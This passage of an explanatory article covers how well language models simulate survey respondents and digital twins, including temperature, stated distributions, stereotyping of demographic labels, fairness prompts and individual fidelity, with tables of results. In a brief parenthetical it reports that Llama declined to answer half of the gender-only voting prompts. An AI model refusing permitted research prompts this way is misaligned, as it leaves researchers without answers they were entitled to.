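Some of the unexplained variation in people's answers is error, because people misread questions or answer carelessly. Suchecki and Florès calculated that such errors could explain the whole difference between people and GPT-5-mini only if they made up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer, which is hard to believe. A more serious limitation is that they used only one prompt format, which called the persona a "consumer" and always listed the values last.

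Simulated answers also cluster on one option more than real answers do. The most common answer accounted for about 46% of each model's responses, compared with 30% of people's. The gap was most extreme for interest in politics, where 89% of GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents were "quite interested", compared with 33% of real respondents. Almost none of the simulated respondents were "not at all interested", although one in five real people were.

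People without an opinion disappear in the same way. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, gives the details for two of the three questions in Verasight's first test, both of which offered "don't know" as an option. On Donald Trump's approval, 3% of people chose it and the model's share rounded to zero. The question on housing asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes:

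| | Limit the rules | Keep them | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 41% | 0% |

Even without the undecided, the model's figure would be 20 points too high and put the wrong side ahead, since 39% of people with an opinion wanted to limit the rules. The personas didn't include how closely someone followed housing policy, and a model that can explain zoning has to be prompted to answer like a person who has never thought about it.

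Real people also combine their opinions in more ways than simulated ones do. Someone may want higher taxes and less immigration, or be religious and favour abortion rights. Suchecki and Florès estimated that describing the answers to all 15 questions takes nearly ten independent patterns for people and about five for each model. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared persona prompts with a version of the small model Phi-3 trained on the Reddit posts of particular groups. The trained version came closer to the distribution of human answers on single questions, while persona prompts did slightly better on the correlations between questions. Neither came close to the human correlations, so matching the answers to each question separately would not be enough.

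### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks among possible tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Near 0 the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at very high values all tokens become nearly equally likely.

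If a model puts 99% on "support", doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers this only to 91%. Matching the true 65% in group A would take a temperature of about 7.4. But if the model also puts 99% on "support" for a third group, in which 95% of people support the policy, the same temperature would lower that figure to 65% too, because its effect doesn't depend on how divided the group really is. Temperature also applies to every word a model writes, so high values produce nonsense. OpenAI does not let users set it for its GPT-5 reasoning models.

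Experiments with raising the temperature have had mixed results. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulated experiments on business decisions, higher temperatures spread the answers out and brought their distribution closer to the human one. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 increased the variance of three chatbots' answers, but the variance stayed far below the human level. The case against lowering the temperature is stronger. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that lowering it made simulated results less accurate with every prompting method tested, and that temperature affects the average answer as well as the spread.

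In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) tested whether the variety added by raising the temperature resembles the variety among real people. They gave three open models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. They compared the correlation between the two questionnaires with the correlation among 2,058 real people. Raising the temperature by 0.4 above each model's default increased the average error in the correlation from 0.41 to 0.47 for Gemma 4, from 0.25 to 0.36 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.23 to 0.31 for Qwen 3.8. Supplying real answers to a questionnaire, by contrast, restored most of the missing variety in Llama's responses without any change in temperature.

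Random noise differs from human variety. A real voter who departs from her group's usual view has reasons, which also shape her other answers and will mostly still hold next week. When a model departs from that view, it does so at random, with no effect on its next answer. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variance between repeated answers was only 12% of the human variance that profiles leave unexplained. Even if it had been 100%, different personas would have dissented each time.

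*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) accepts that a model's probabilities do not directly represent human diversity, but still recommends that researchers test several temperatures. This is a reasonable way to check how much a result depends on the temperature setting, but the repeated answers are still not a sample of people.

### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher can also ask the model what share of a group would choose each option, instead of asking it to answer as one person. For a question about trust in vaccines, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives the example of a model that returns 0.7 for "a lot", 0.2 for "somewhat" and 0.05 for each of the other two options. Researchers call this a verbalised distribution. It differs from the model's token probabilities, which *On the Alignment of Large Language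 Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes as usually much more concentrated than human opinion. Even the most common answer can differ between the two, a conflict that *Speak vs. Know* (2026) sets out to measure.

Distributions that a model states directly are usually more accurate than the alternatives. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found them closer to human data than repeated single answers for most general-purpose models, though not for models specially trained to imitate behaviour. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, for Americans as a whole and for six groups. The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. Guessing equal shares for all four options scores 0.271.

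| Model | Answering as people | Estimating shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no post-training | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, no post-training | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, no post-training | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |

All three post-trained models did far worse than equal guessing when they answered as people, but two beat it when they estimated shares. The models evidently still contain much of the knowledge about disagreement, but their answers don't reflect it when they play a person. Claude scored best, although training text that runs to 2024 or 2025 may include reports of the 2019 results.

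An estimated distribution is a forecast about a group and contains no individual respondents. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, points out that turning it into simulated records requires a rule for drawing them. Suppose a model correctly estimates that half of a group wants higher taxes and half wants less immigration. Those estimates are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 50% of the group wanting both. The size of this overlap doesn't matter when reporting overall support for each position, but it is the main question in a study of which voters might switch parties.

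A compromise is to keep the personas but ask the model how likely each one is to give each answer. Verasight did this with GPT-5.4 for 1,000 simulated adults and 16 questions. The estimate of Trump's approval was off by only 2.1 points, but the average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans. Instead of agreeing too much, simulated members of each party disagreed too much, and the parties differed too little from each other, because both parties' answers were too close to 50/50. The personas may have contributed to the error, because Verasight had to infer each one's party, ideology and past vote statistically, and mismatched traits would blur the differences between parties.

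### Using models without post-training

The table above is also relevant to the last remedy, because in all three pairs the version without post-training was much better at simulating people's answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues set up the prompt as an interview, let the models reply in their own words and had another model sort the replies into the survey's options. They ran the post-trained versions at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety, but the wording of their replies was still 8 to 14 times more repetitive than that of the versions without post-training. The post-trained versions also made the differences between groups roughly twice as large as they really are, while the others shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

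One possible explanation is that post-training gives a model a single character, the helpful assistant, which then plays every voter, so their answers are too similar. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all output less random. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The gain is limited for a pollster. The versions without post-training beat equal guessing in only 11 of 21 comparisons on the measure in the table, though they did so in 20 of 21 on a measure that gives credit for neighbouring options. The models tested are also small. The leading companies do not release their largest models without post-training, so outsiders cannot check whether the advantage holds for those models.

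## Why labels such as gender and education count for too much

When Grief-Albert and colleagues had post-trained models answer as members of different groups, the models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size. Some differences are real. American women vote Democratic somewhat more often than men, so a simulation that gave both the same vote share would be wrong. A model is right to use a label such as "woman" or "high school diploma" if the label helps predict the vote beyond the rest of the profile, but it stereotypes when it gives the label more weight than the label has among real voters.

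In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that their simulated elections exaggerated differences in voting by gender, race and education, as well as the link between ideology and vote choice. The Pew Research Center, which experiments with simulated respondents but does not report results from them, lists stereotyping as a common fault of AI estimates and says they represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

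### How much weight a label gets

Qi and colleagues measured how much individual labels affected the results when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B simulated ANES voters. They included everyone who reported voting for one of the two main parties and had a complete profile: 3,793 people in 2012, 1,978 in 2016 and 5,141 in 2020. Each profile gave race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. It left out party identification, which gave the other labels more influence.

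The group error is the distance between a group's simulated and reported Democratic shares. If 50% of a group reported voting Democratic and the model predicts 40%, the error is 10 points. For 2020, both models matched about 85% of individual votes, and their overall vote shares were off by only 3.1 points (Claude) and 1.4 points (Llama). Both were within a point for Black voters but overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by about 14 points. The Native American figure is imprecise because the group had only 89 members.

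The racial groups a model got wrong changed from one election to the next, but the errors for gender and education were more consistent. Claude underestimated men's Democratic share by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points in the three elections, and overestimated women's by 3.3, 8.6 and 3.5. It underestimated the share among voters with no more than a high school education by 4.7, 7.6 and 10.8 points. Llama also underestimated the Democratic share of men and of less educated voters every time. Some of the largest errors were for groups defined by two labels. In several of the tests, a model underestimated the Democratic share of Hispanic men, or of Hispanic voters with no more than a high school education, by 15 to 22 points.

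Gap amplification expresses this kind of error as a single number. For two groups, it is the simulated gap divided by the real one:

gap amplification = (simulated share of women − simulated share of men) / (real share of women − real share of men)

With more than two groups, the measure is the slope of a line fitted through them, with real shares on the horizontal axis, simulated shares on the vertical axis and more weight for larger groups. A slope of 1 means that the differences between groups are faithful to the real ones, a higher slope means that they are exaggerated, and a lower slope means that the groups are too alike. The measure ignores any error that shifts all groups by the same amount, so it has to be read together with the group errors.

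Qi and colleagues calculated it for the 2020 election with two kinds of prompt, one containing only a label and the other containing the full profile. They ran the label-only prompt 20 times per group, alternating the order of the candidates.

| Label | Claude, label alone | Claude, full profile | Llama, label alone | Llama, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.1 | 1.10 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 18.1 | 3.58 | 11.8 | 2.34 |
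| Education | 4.8 | 1.34 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

Given only a label, Claude named the same candidate all 20 times for every group. If women all vote one way and men the other, the simulated gap is 100 points. The ratio of 18.1 therefore implies a real gap of about 5.5 points in this sample. Claude was just as absolute about race, but its ratio is much lower because real racial gaps are much larger. The label-alone figures thus say more about how far apart the real groups are than about which stereotype is strongest. (Llama declined to answer half of the gender-only prompts, mostly those about men.)

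The figures for the full profile matter more for a silicon sample. Adding the other five facts reduced racial differences to about their real size, but Claude still turned a gender gap of 5.5 points into one of nearly 20. The ratio of 3.58 is imprecise because the real gap is small (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.4), but even the low end means a simulated gap more than twice the real one. The result for race may be good partly because the model learned vote shares by race in training, as news organisations publish them after every election.

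### Taking a label out of the profile

If a model gives a label too much weight, leaving the label out should reduce the model's errors. Qi and colleagues removed race, gender and education in turn from the 2020 profiles. The table gives Claude's errors in percentage points.

| Label removed | Worst group error, before → after | Mean group error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 |
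| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 |
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 |

Removing gender cut the worst error between men and women by 42%, and removing education cut the worst error between education groups by 64%. Removing race raised the mean error by 42%, a statistically significant increase. It also raised the worst racial error, but that rise could be chance. For Llama, removing gender cut the worst error by 22%, removing race raised the mean error by 41%, and removing education made no significant difference to either error. Individual accuracy barely changed in any of these tests, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed these effects.

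The rest of a profile can replace gender more easily than race. When the prompt left out gender, Claude still produced a gap between men and women 1.3 times the real one, which it must have inferred from ideology, education and the other facts. When the prompt also stated gender, Claude apparently counted the same difference twice. Race is harder to infer the vote without, because many Black Americans who call themselves conservative vote Democratic, for instance, so their ideology alone is a poor guide to their votes. When the prompt left out race, the Democratic share Claude produced for Black voters went from within a point of the real figure to 18.5 points too low.

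Removing gender also made the overall result less accurate, which is only partly visible in the group errors. With an amplification of 1.3, errors of this size are possible only if the simulated shares of men and women were both wrong in the same direction, by roughly five or six points. The error in the overall result must then have grown from about 3 points to about 5. Removing the label would therefore give a pollster a better estimate of the gender gap but a worse estimate of the overall result.

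The experiment does not show that gender and education should always be left out of profiles. Gender may add information that the rest of the profile lacks when the question concerns something like access to abortion, or when the profile does not include ideology. Checking this requires real answers from men and women to a similar question.

### Repeated queries and fairness instructions

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer is a common way to make its output more reliable, but it works only when mistakes are independent. If each run has a 20% chance of being wrong about a voter, the majority of five independent runs is wrong only about 6% of the time. But Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. If Claude misjudges a voter because he is a man, it is likely to repeat the mistake in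 all five runs. Using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the worst racial error for either model in any election, and the errors for gender and education stayed almost the same.

Qi and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair. One instruction asked them to consider individual factors such as ideology, and to avoid "systematically under-representing the voting preferences" of the person's racial or ethnic community. With this instruction, Claude's error for Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The increase was statistically significant, though in a group of 89 it is a net change of 12 people. The error for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in 2012 also rose, from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

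The result is probably due to the instruction's wording, which presupposes that a community has a preference of its own and tells the model not to neglect it. Claude already overestimated how Democratic Native Americans are, so giving the label more weight led it to classify more of them as Democrats. Amplification for race rose from 1.10 to 1.27. The instruction did not mention gender or education, and men's Democratic share remained 8 to 11 points too low.

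A longer prompt separated the two considerations, with one block on individual factors and another on the community. For Claude, racial errors still tended to grow, though less. Llama improved in 2012 and 2016, when it had made the whole electorate too Republican. In 2012 the longer prompt cut Llama's overall error from 8.3 points to 1.9 and its worst gender error from 12.7 points to 5.4. The prompt raised the Democratic share across all groups, but men and the less educated still came out too Republican. In 2020, when Llama had no such overall Republican bias, the prompt did not significantly reduce any of the worst errors.

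Because Llama's parameters are public, the researchers could also change the model's internal computation, using a method called activation steering. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for 100 white voters and 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian voters, found the direction in which the two sets differed most, and added a small step in that direction while the model answered. This switched the model's answer to the Democrat for 315 voters and to the Republican for only 52, which raised the overall error from 1.4 to 6.6 points and the worst gender error from 5.2 to 10.1. At eight times the strength, the model chose the Democrat for all 200 voters in a trial.

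The failure is weak evidence against activation steering in general, because the researchers chose a direction that captured who the voter was, not whether the model was simulating that voter correctly. They also applied it to everyone, including groups whose Democratic share was already too high. They suggest comparing correctly and incorrectly simulated voters within a group instead, but have not yet tried this.

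### Why equal treatment is the wrong standard

Most research on fair AI concerns decisions such as hiring, where fairness usually means treating similar people alike whatever their group. A simulated electorate, however, should reproduce real political differences between groups. Suppose that 90% of one group and 50% of another, equally large, vote Democratic. A model that predicts 70% for both gets the overall result right but is wrong by 20 points about each group.

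Each group's simulated share should match its real one. Equal errors across groups are not enough, because a model that puts every group 10 points too far towards the Democrats keeps the gaps between groups at the right size but gets every group's result wrong. Judging a simulation's fairness therefore requires data on the real shares as well as the simulation's output.

This is also why general-purpose methods for reducing bias are risky here. Training a model not to connect race with politics may make it a fairer assistant but a less accurate simulator of Black voters. The opposite remedy, reminding the model of a group's distinctive views, led Claude to exaggerate them.

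### Party labels, rare groups and the order of facts

Party is the most informative label in American politics, but a model can still rely on it too much. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had a wide range of models answer 30 policy questions as respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans. The researchers compared how strongly each trait predicted the real and the simulated answers. The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately.

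The draft gives the most detail for the outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo. The error is the average distance between real and simulated support, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the simulated majority matched the real one.

| Group | People | Average error | Correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
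| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The error for everyone is smaller than the error for either party, so the parties' errors must partly cancel out, as they would if the model made Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative. Newer models also did worse on Republicans than on Democrats. On a typical question, Grok 4.1 Fast was off by 12 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans, and GPT-5 mini was off by 11 and 19.

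Some sellers of simulated respondents promote them as a way to reach people whom surveys rarely reach, such as Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues conclude that the models do much worse on such groups, but their table supports this only in part. The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for white ones, but the model identified the majority view of Black Republicans on only half of the issues, no better than chance. This could happen if Black Republicans are more evenly divided than white ones, because a moderate error would then be enough to put the wrong side ahead. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its results may also show the wrong majority on the closest issues.

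They also tested whether the order of the facts in a profile matters. They shuffled the demographic and ideological facts of 200 respondents 100 times, keeping the wording the same, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each time. Support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the question. Support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. These are the extremes of 100 attempts, and most orderings gave results much closer together. Some of the variation may also be ordinary randomness, since the draft does not report how much the answers varied when the order stayed the same.

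Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, made that comparison with newer models, but reversed the answer options instead of shuffling the profile. On questions from the General Social Survey, a US survey, reversing the options changed 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8% of those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Running an identical prompt twice changed only 1.1% and 2.6%, respectively. Rewriting the profile from a list into a sentence changed about 9%. Real respondents also react to the order of options, but their opinions don't depend on the order in which a researcher lists their age and religion.

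### When the gaps are too small

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that language models typically understated differences between groups rather than exaggerating them. The researchers gave eleven open models 15 demographic facts about each respondent in two US surveys, along with eight of that person's earlier answers. For group differences that were statistically reliable and at least 5 points among real people, the typical simulated difference was 21% of the real size. A conventional statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions recovered 74% of the real size in one survey and 55% in the other.

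The models did much better with people's circumstances than with their attitudes. In the survey on economic inequality, they reproduced 76% of the differences in matters such as savings and debts, but 22% of the differences in opinions. White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so.

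A model can give a label more weight than a person's own earlier answers on one question and still produce too small a difference between groups on another. Wang and colleagues also gave each respondent somebody else's demographic profile while keeping the respondent's own earlier answers. Among real people, those with incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the simulated answers, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income stated in the prompt, but only 2 points when they grouped them by the respondents' real incomes.

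Chen and colleagues found that simulation widened the gaps between groups instead of shrinking them. They compared the groups with the highest and lowest support on each of ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap was 2.3 times the real one in the first survey and 2.5 times in the second. In one extreme case, real education groups differed by less than 5 points on whether government should provide for people, while simulated ones differed by 74. With only about 100 simulated respondents per question, some groups will have come out highest or lowest by chance, which inflates the ratios, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a 74-point gap.

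### Does the answer format explain the conflict?

Chen and colleagues calculated those gaps from single answers, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities for all the options. A possible explanation is that forcing a model to choose exaggerates gaps and using its probabilities shrinks them.

The arithmetic partly supports this, but a single answer per person exaggerates the gap only if the researcher or the model favours the likeliest option. Recording the likeliest answer for each person can widen a gap, as in the earlier 65/35 example, or erase one. If the software instead draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, the gap is the same, on average, as when researchers average those probabilities.

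Wang and colleagues suggest that drawing one answer per person might enlarge the small gaps they found. They point to a Pew Research Center test from September 2026, in which single answers made common attitudes within a group look nearly unanimous. Random draws from the same probabilities would not exaggerate attitudes in this way. That would require a model whose probabilities were already lopsided, as those of post-trained models often are, or a prompt that changed them.

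Two comparisons within the same models suggest that format does not fully explain why labels count for too much. Llama's gender gap in the three elections was 2.6, 2.9 and 2.3 times the real one when Qi and colleagues took the majority answer from five runs, and 2.6, 2.9 and 2.4 times when they averaged the runs. Averaging did not shrink the gap, because Llama usually gave the same answer each time.

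Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same models in two ways, asking for either a single answer or the probability of each option. They measured how much of the variation in the models' answers a label accounts for, then subtracted the same figure for real people. A positive result means the label counts for too much. The table gives the typical excess, in percentage points, for the two models that always returned usable probabilities.

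| Model | US survey, single answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, single answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

Asking for probabilities reduced the excess for Llama but not consistently for Claude, and labels still counted for too much in every case. These excesses may be partly due to sample size, because a label appears to explain more in a small sample. Seven political categories would explain about 6% of the variation in 100 random answers, but the biggest excesses are far greater. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations.

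The share of variation that a label explains can rise even as the gap between groups shrinks. For example, two equal groups might have real answers that average 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group. The label then accounts for about 4% of the variation. If a model gives averages of 5.4 and 5.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, the gap is a fifth of its real size, but the label accounts for 20% of the variation because the simulated people within each group hardly differ. A simulation could therefore understate the gap between groups and still produce the result Chen and colleagues found, that labels explain too much of the variation.

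The studies also differed in what they compared. Wang and colleagues left out real differences below 5 points, which are the easiest to exaggerate many times over, while Chen and colleagues included them. This makes the ratios differ more, but it cannot explain a figure as low as 0.21, because the conventional model recovered far more of the same differences. Wang and colleagues' profiles also left out party and ideology, and most of their questions were about opinions, whereas Qi and colleagues simulated votes.

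In Verasight's test with GPT-5.4, elicited probabilities made the parties too alike, which fits the idea that asking for probabilities shrinks gaps between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest that post-training matters as well. There is good evidence that recording the most likely answer can exaggerate a gap, but weaker evidence that asking for probabilities shrinks one. On this evidence, a pollster can't tell from the answer format alone whether a simulated gap is too wide or too narrow.

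## Whether more personal data makes a twin of a particular person

A model given only a voter's sex, race and education must rely mostly on what its training text associates with those labels. To represent particular people more closely, researchers have given models two-hour interviews, hundreds of earlier survey answers and years of social media posts. They then measured individual fidelity, which is the agreement between a twin's answers and those of the person it represents.

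### Three measures of individual fidelity

Raw accuracy is the share of questions on which the twin and the person choose the same option. For answers on a scale, researchers usually divide the average distance between the twin's and the person's answers by the largest possible distance, then subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is one step off out of a possible six and scores 0.83.

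People also don't always give the same answer when asked a question again. Relative accuracy accounts for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency on a retest, usually about two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 72% of them, the twin's relative accuracy is 90%. The person's consistency is a useful comparison, but a twin's accuracy can exceed it. Someone who says "yes" to a question four times out of five, more or less at random, will agree with their own earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a twin that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

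For each question, correlation across people measures whether the people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise linearly with people's, and 0 if a twin's answer doesn't help predict its person's. An error that shifts all the twins' answers by the same amount doesn't affect it.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people favour a policy and 100 oppose it. Twins that all say "favour" have a raw accuracy of 90%. If people repeat their own answers 95% of the time, the twins' relative accuracy is about 95% (90/95), even though they identify none of the opponents. Because the twins' answers don't vary, their correlation with people's answers is undefined, and researchers usually record it as 0. A second set of twins correctly labels 60 of the 100 opponents but mislabels 100 supporters. Its raw accuracy is lower, at 86%, but its correlation is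 0.40, and it would be much more useful to a campaign looking for opponents.

### What interviews add

Two results did most to persuade people that twins of individuals work, and both relied on relative accuracy. The first version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey (GSS). *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions. Twins built from those answers matched 72% of the answers that the researchers had held back, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again.

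Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, asking about their life story and their views on current issues and following up on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then completed the GSS, a personality questionnaire, several experiments and five real-money economic games. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. To make a twin, the researchers put a person's data in the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. A 2026 revision repeats the exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives its results on 150 GSS questions, and the last column divides accuracy by people's own consistency.

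| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Twin given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
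| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A relative accuracy of 85% is less impressive given that predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%. But an interview closes half of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeat their own answers, and the combined data closes two thirds, while demographic facts close only about 5%.

Most of this gain requires much less than two hours of conversation. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so the twins depend mainly on the facts in an interview and hardly at all on how the person speaks. Even after the researchers removed 27 survey questions that duplicated interview questions, the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis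 for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This is a legitimate use of an interview, but it means that the gain depends on how much the interview overlaps with the later questions.

The twins also became less generic. Twins with only demographic facts agreed with a model that had no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the person 61% of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with that model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. But even the best-informed twins were too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 in people, 0.57 in the demographic twins and 0.38 in the best-informed twins, so a conservative's twin gives the expected conservative answer more often than the conservative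 does.

Extra data did not improve predictions of choices about money. In the economic games, where participants made decisions such as how much to share with a stranger, twins with demographic facts were off by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and twins with interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. What people said about themselves, even at length, was a poor guide to how generous they would be, which is a reason for caution when predicting behaviour rather than opinions.

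Three of the researchers founded the start-up Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. The interviews are private, so outsiders cannot build twins from them.

### The Columbia mega-study

The least favourable evidence comes from *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026), by a team centred on Columbia University that included the creators of Twin-2K-500. The team invited people from that dataset back for 19 new studies, each with a preregistered plan (one fixed in advance). In total, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a particular job. Some of the material had never been published, so no model could have learned those results in training.

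Each person's twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The answers covered personality (279 questions), reasoning ability, economic preferences, reactions to classic psychology experiments, and 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology. The researchers also ran the model with only the 14 facts and, separately, with no personal information.

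| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers instead of 14 facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra data raised the correlation by about a third, to 0.197, but this is still low and leaves about 96% of the variation in people's answers unexplained. The model without personal information has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.

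Correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy, as Peng and colleagues illustrate with two people who share the same demographics. One rates their feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7, and the other rates it at 4. Twins built from demographics predict 3 for both, so each is one point off. Twins built from the full data predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but leaves each prediction one point off. The pattern was similar for one real outcome, where the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Such twins could help a campaign decide whom to call first, but not predict what each person will say.

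The full twins' answers were also closer to the demographic twins' answers (an average distance of 0.132 of the scale) than to the real people's (0.252). Peng and colleagues take this as evidence of stereotyping. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because human answers contain noise that no twin can reproduce. On other questions, the same panel's answers differed from their own earlier answers by an average of 0.183 of the scale (a retest accuracy of 0.817). Stronger evidence of stereotyping is that adding so much personal data barely improved on using demographic facts alone.

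The twins' answers correlated less closely with people's own answers on political questions, and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins did relatively well on personality and social behaviour. Compared with the people they represented, they expressed more trust, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's health care and more support for government regulation of hidden fees. They also expressed less concern about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising, a bias that a left–right scale would not capture.

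### Who gets the worst twin

In the Columbia data, twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. In a Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) likewise describe surveys of digital twins as especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

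Twins may be more accurate for moderates partly because of how accuracy is measured. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin that stays near the middle of a scale will be close to anyone else who does. A vote has no middle option, and in Argyle and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3, independents' votes were the hardest to match. A claim about how well twins represent moderates should therefore specify the kind of question.

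Better data may shrink some of these gaps. In the revised results of Park and colleagues, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst represented education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographic facts to 2.7 with interviews and survey answers. The gap between ideological groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2. People's own consistency on the retest also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so the remaining gap in accuracy could reflect that some groups answer less consistently.

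Richer data also doesn't necessarily push a twin to the left. Li and colleagues found that richer persona descriptions made simulated outcomes more progressive. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Twin-2K-500, describes this as a "blue shift." But language models had written the extra detail in Li and colleagues' personas. Park and colleagues used detail from the participants themselves and found almost no lean in either direction on 92 politically relevant questions.

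### Why the two bodies of evidence disagree

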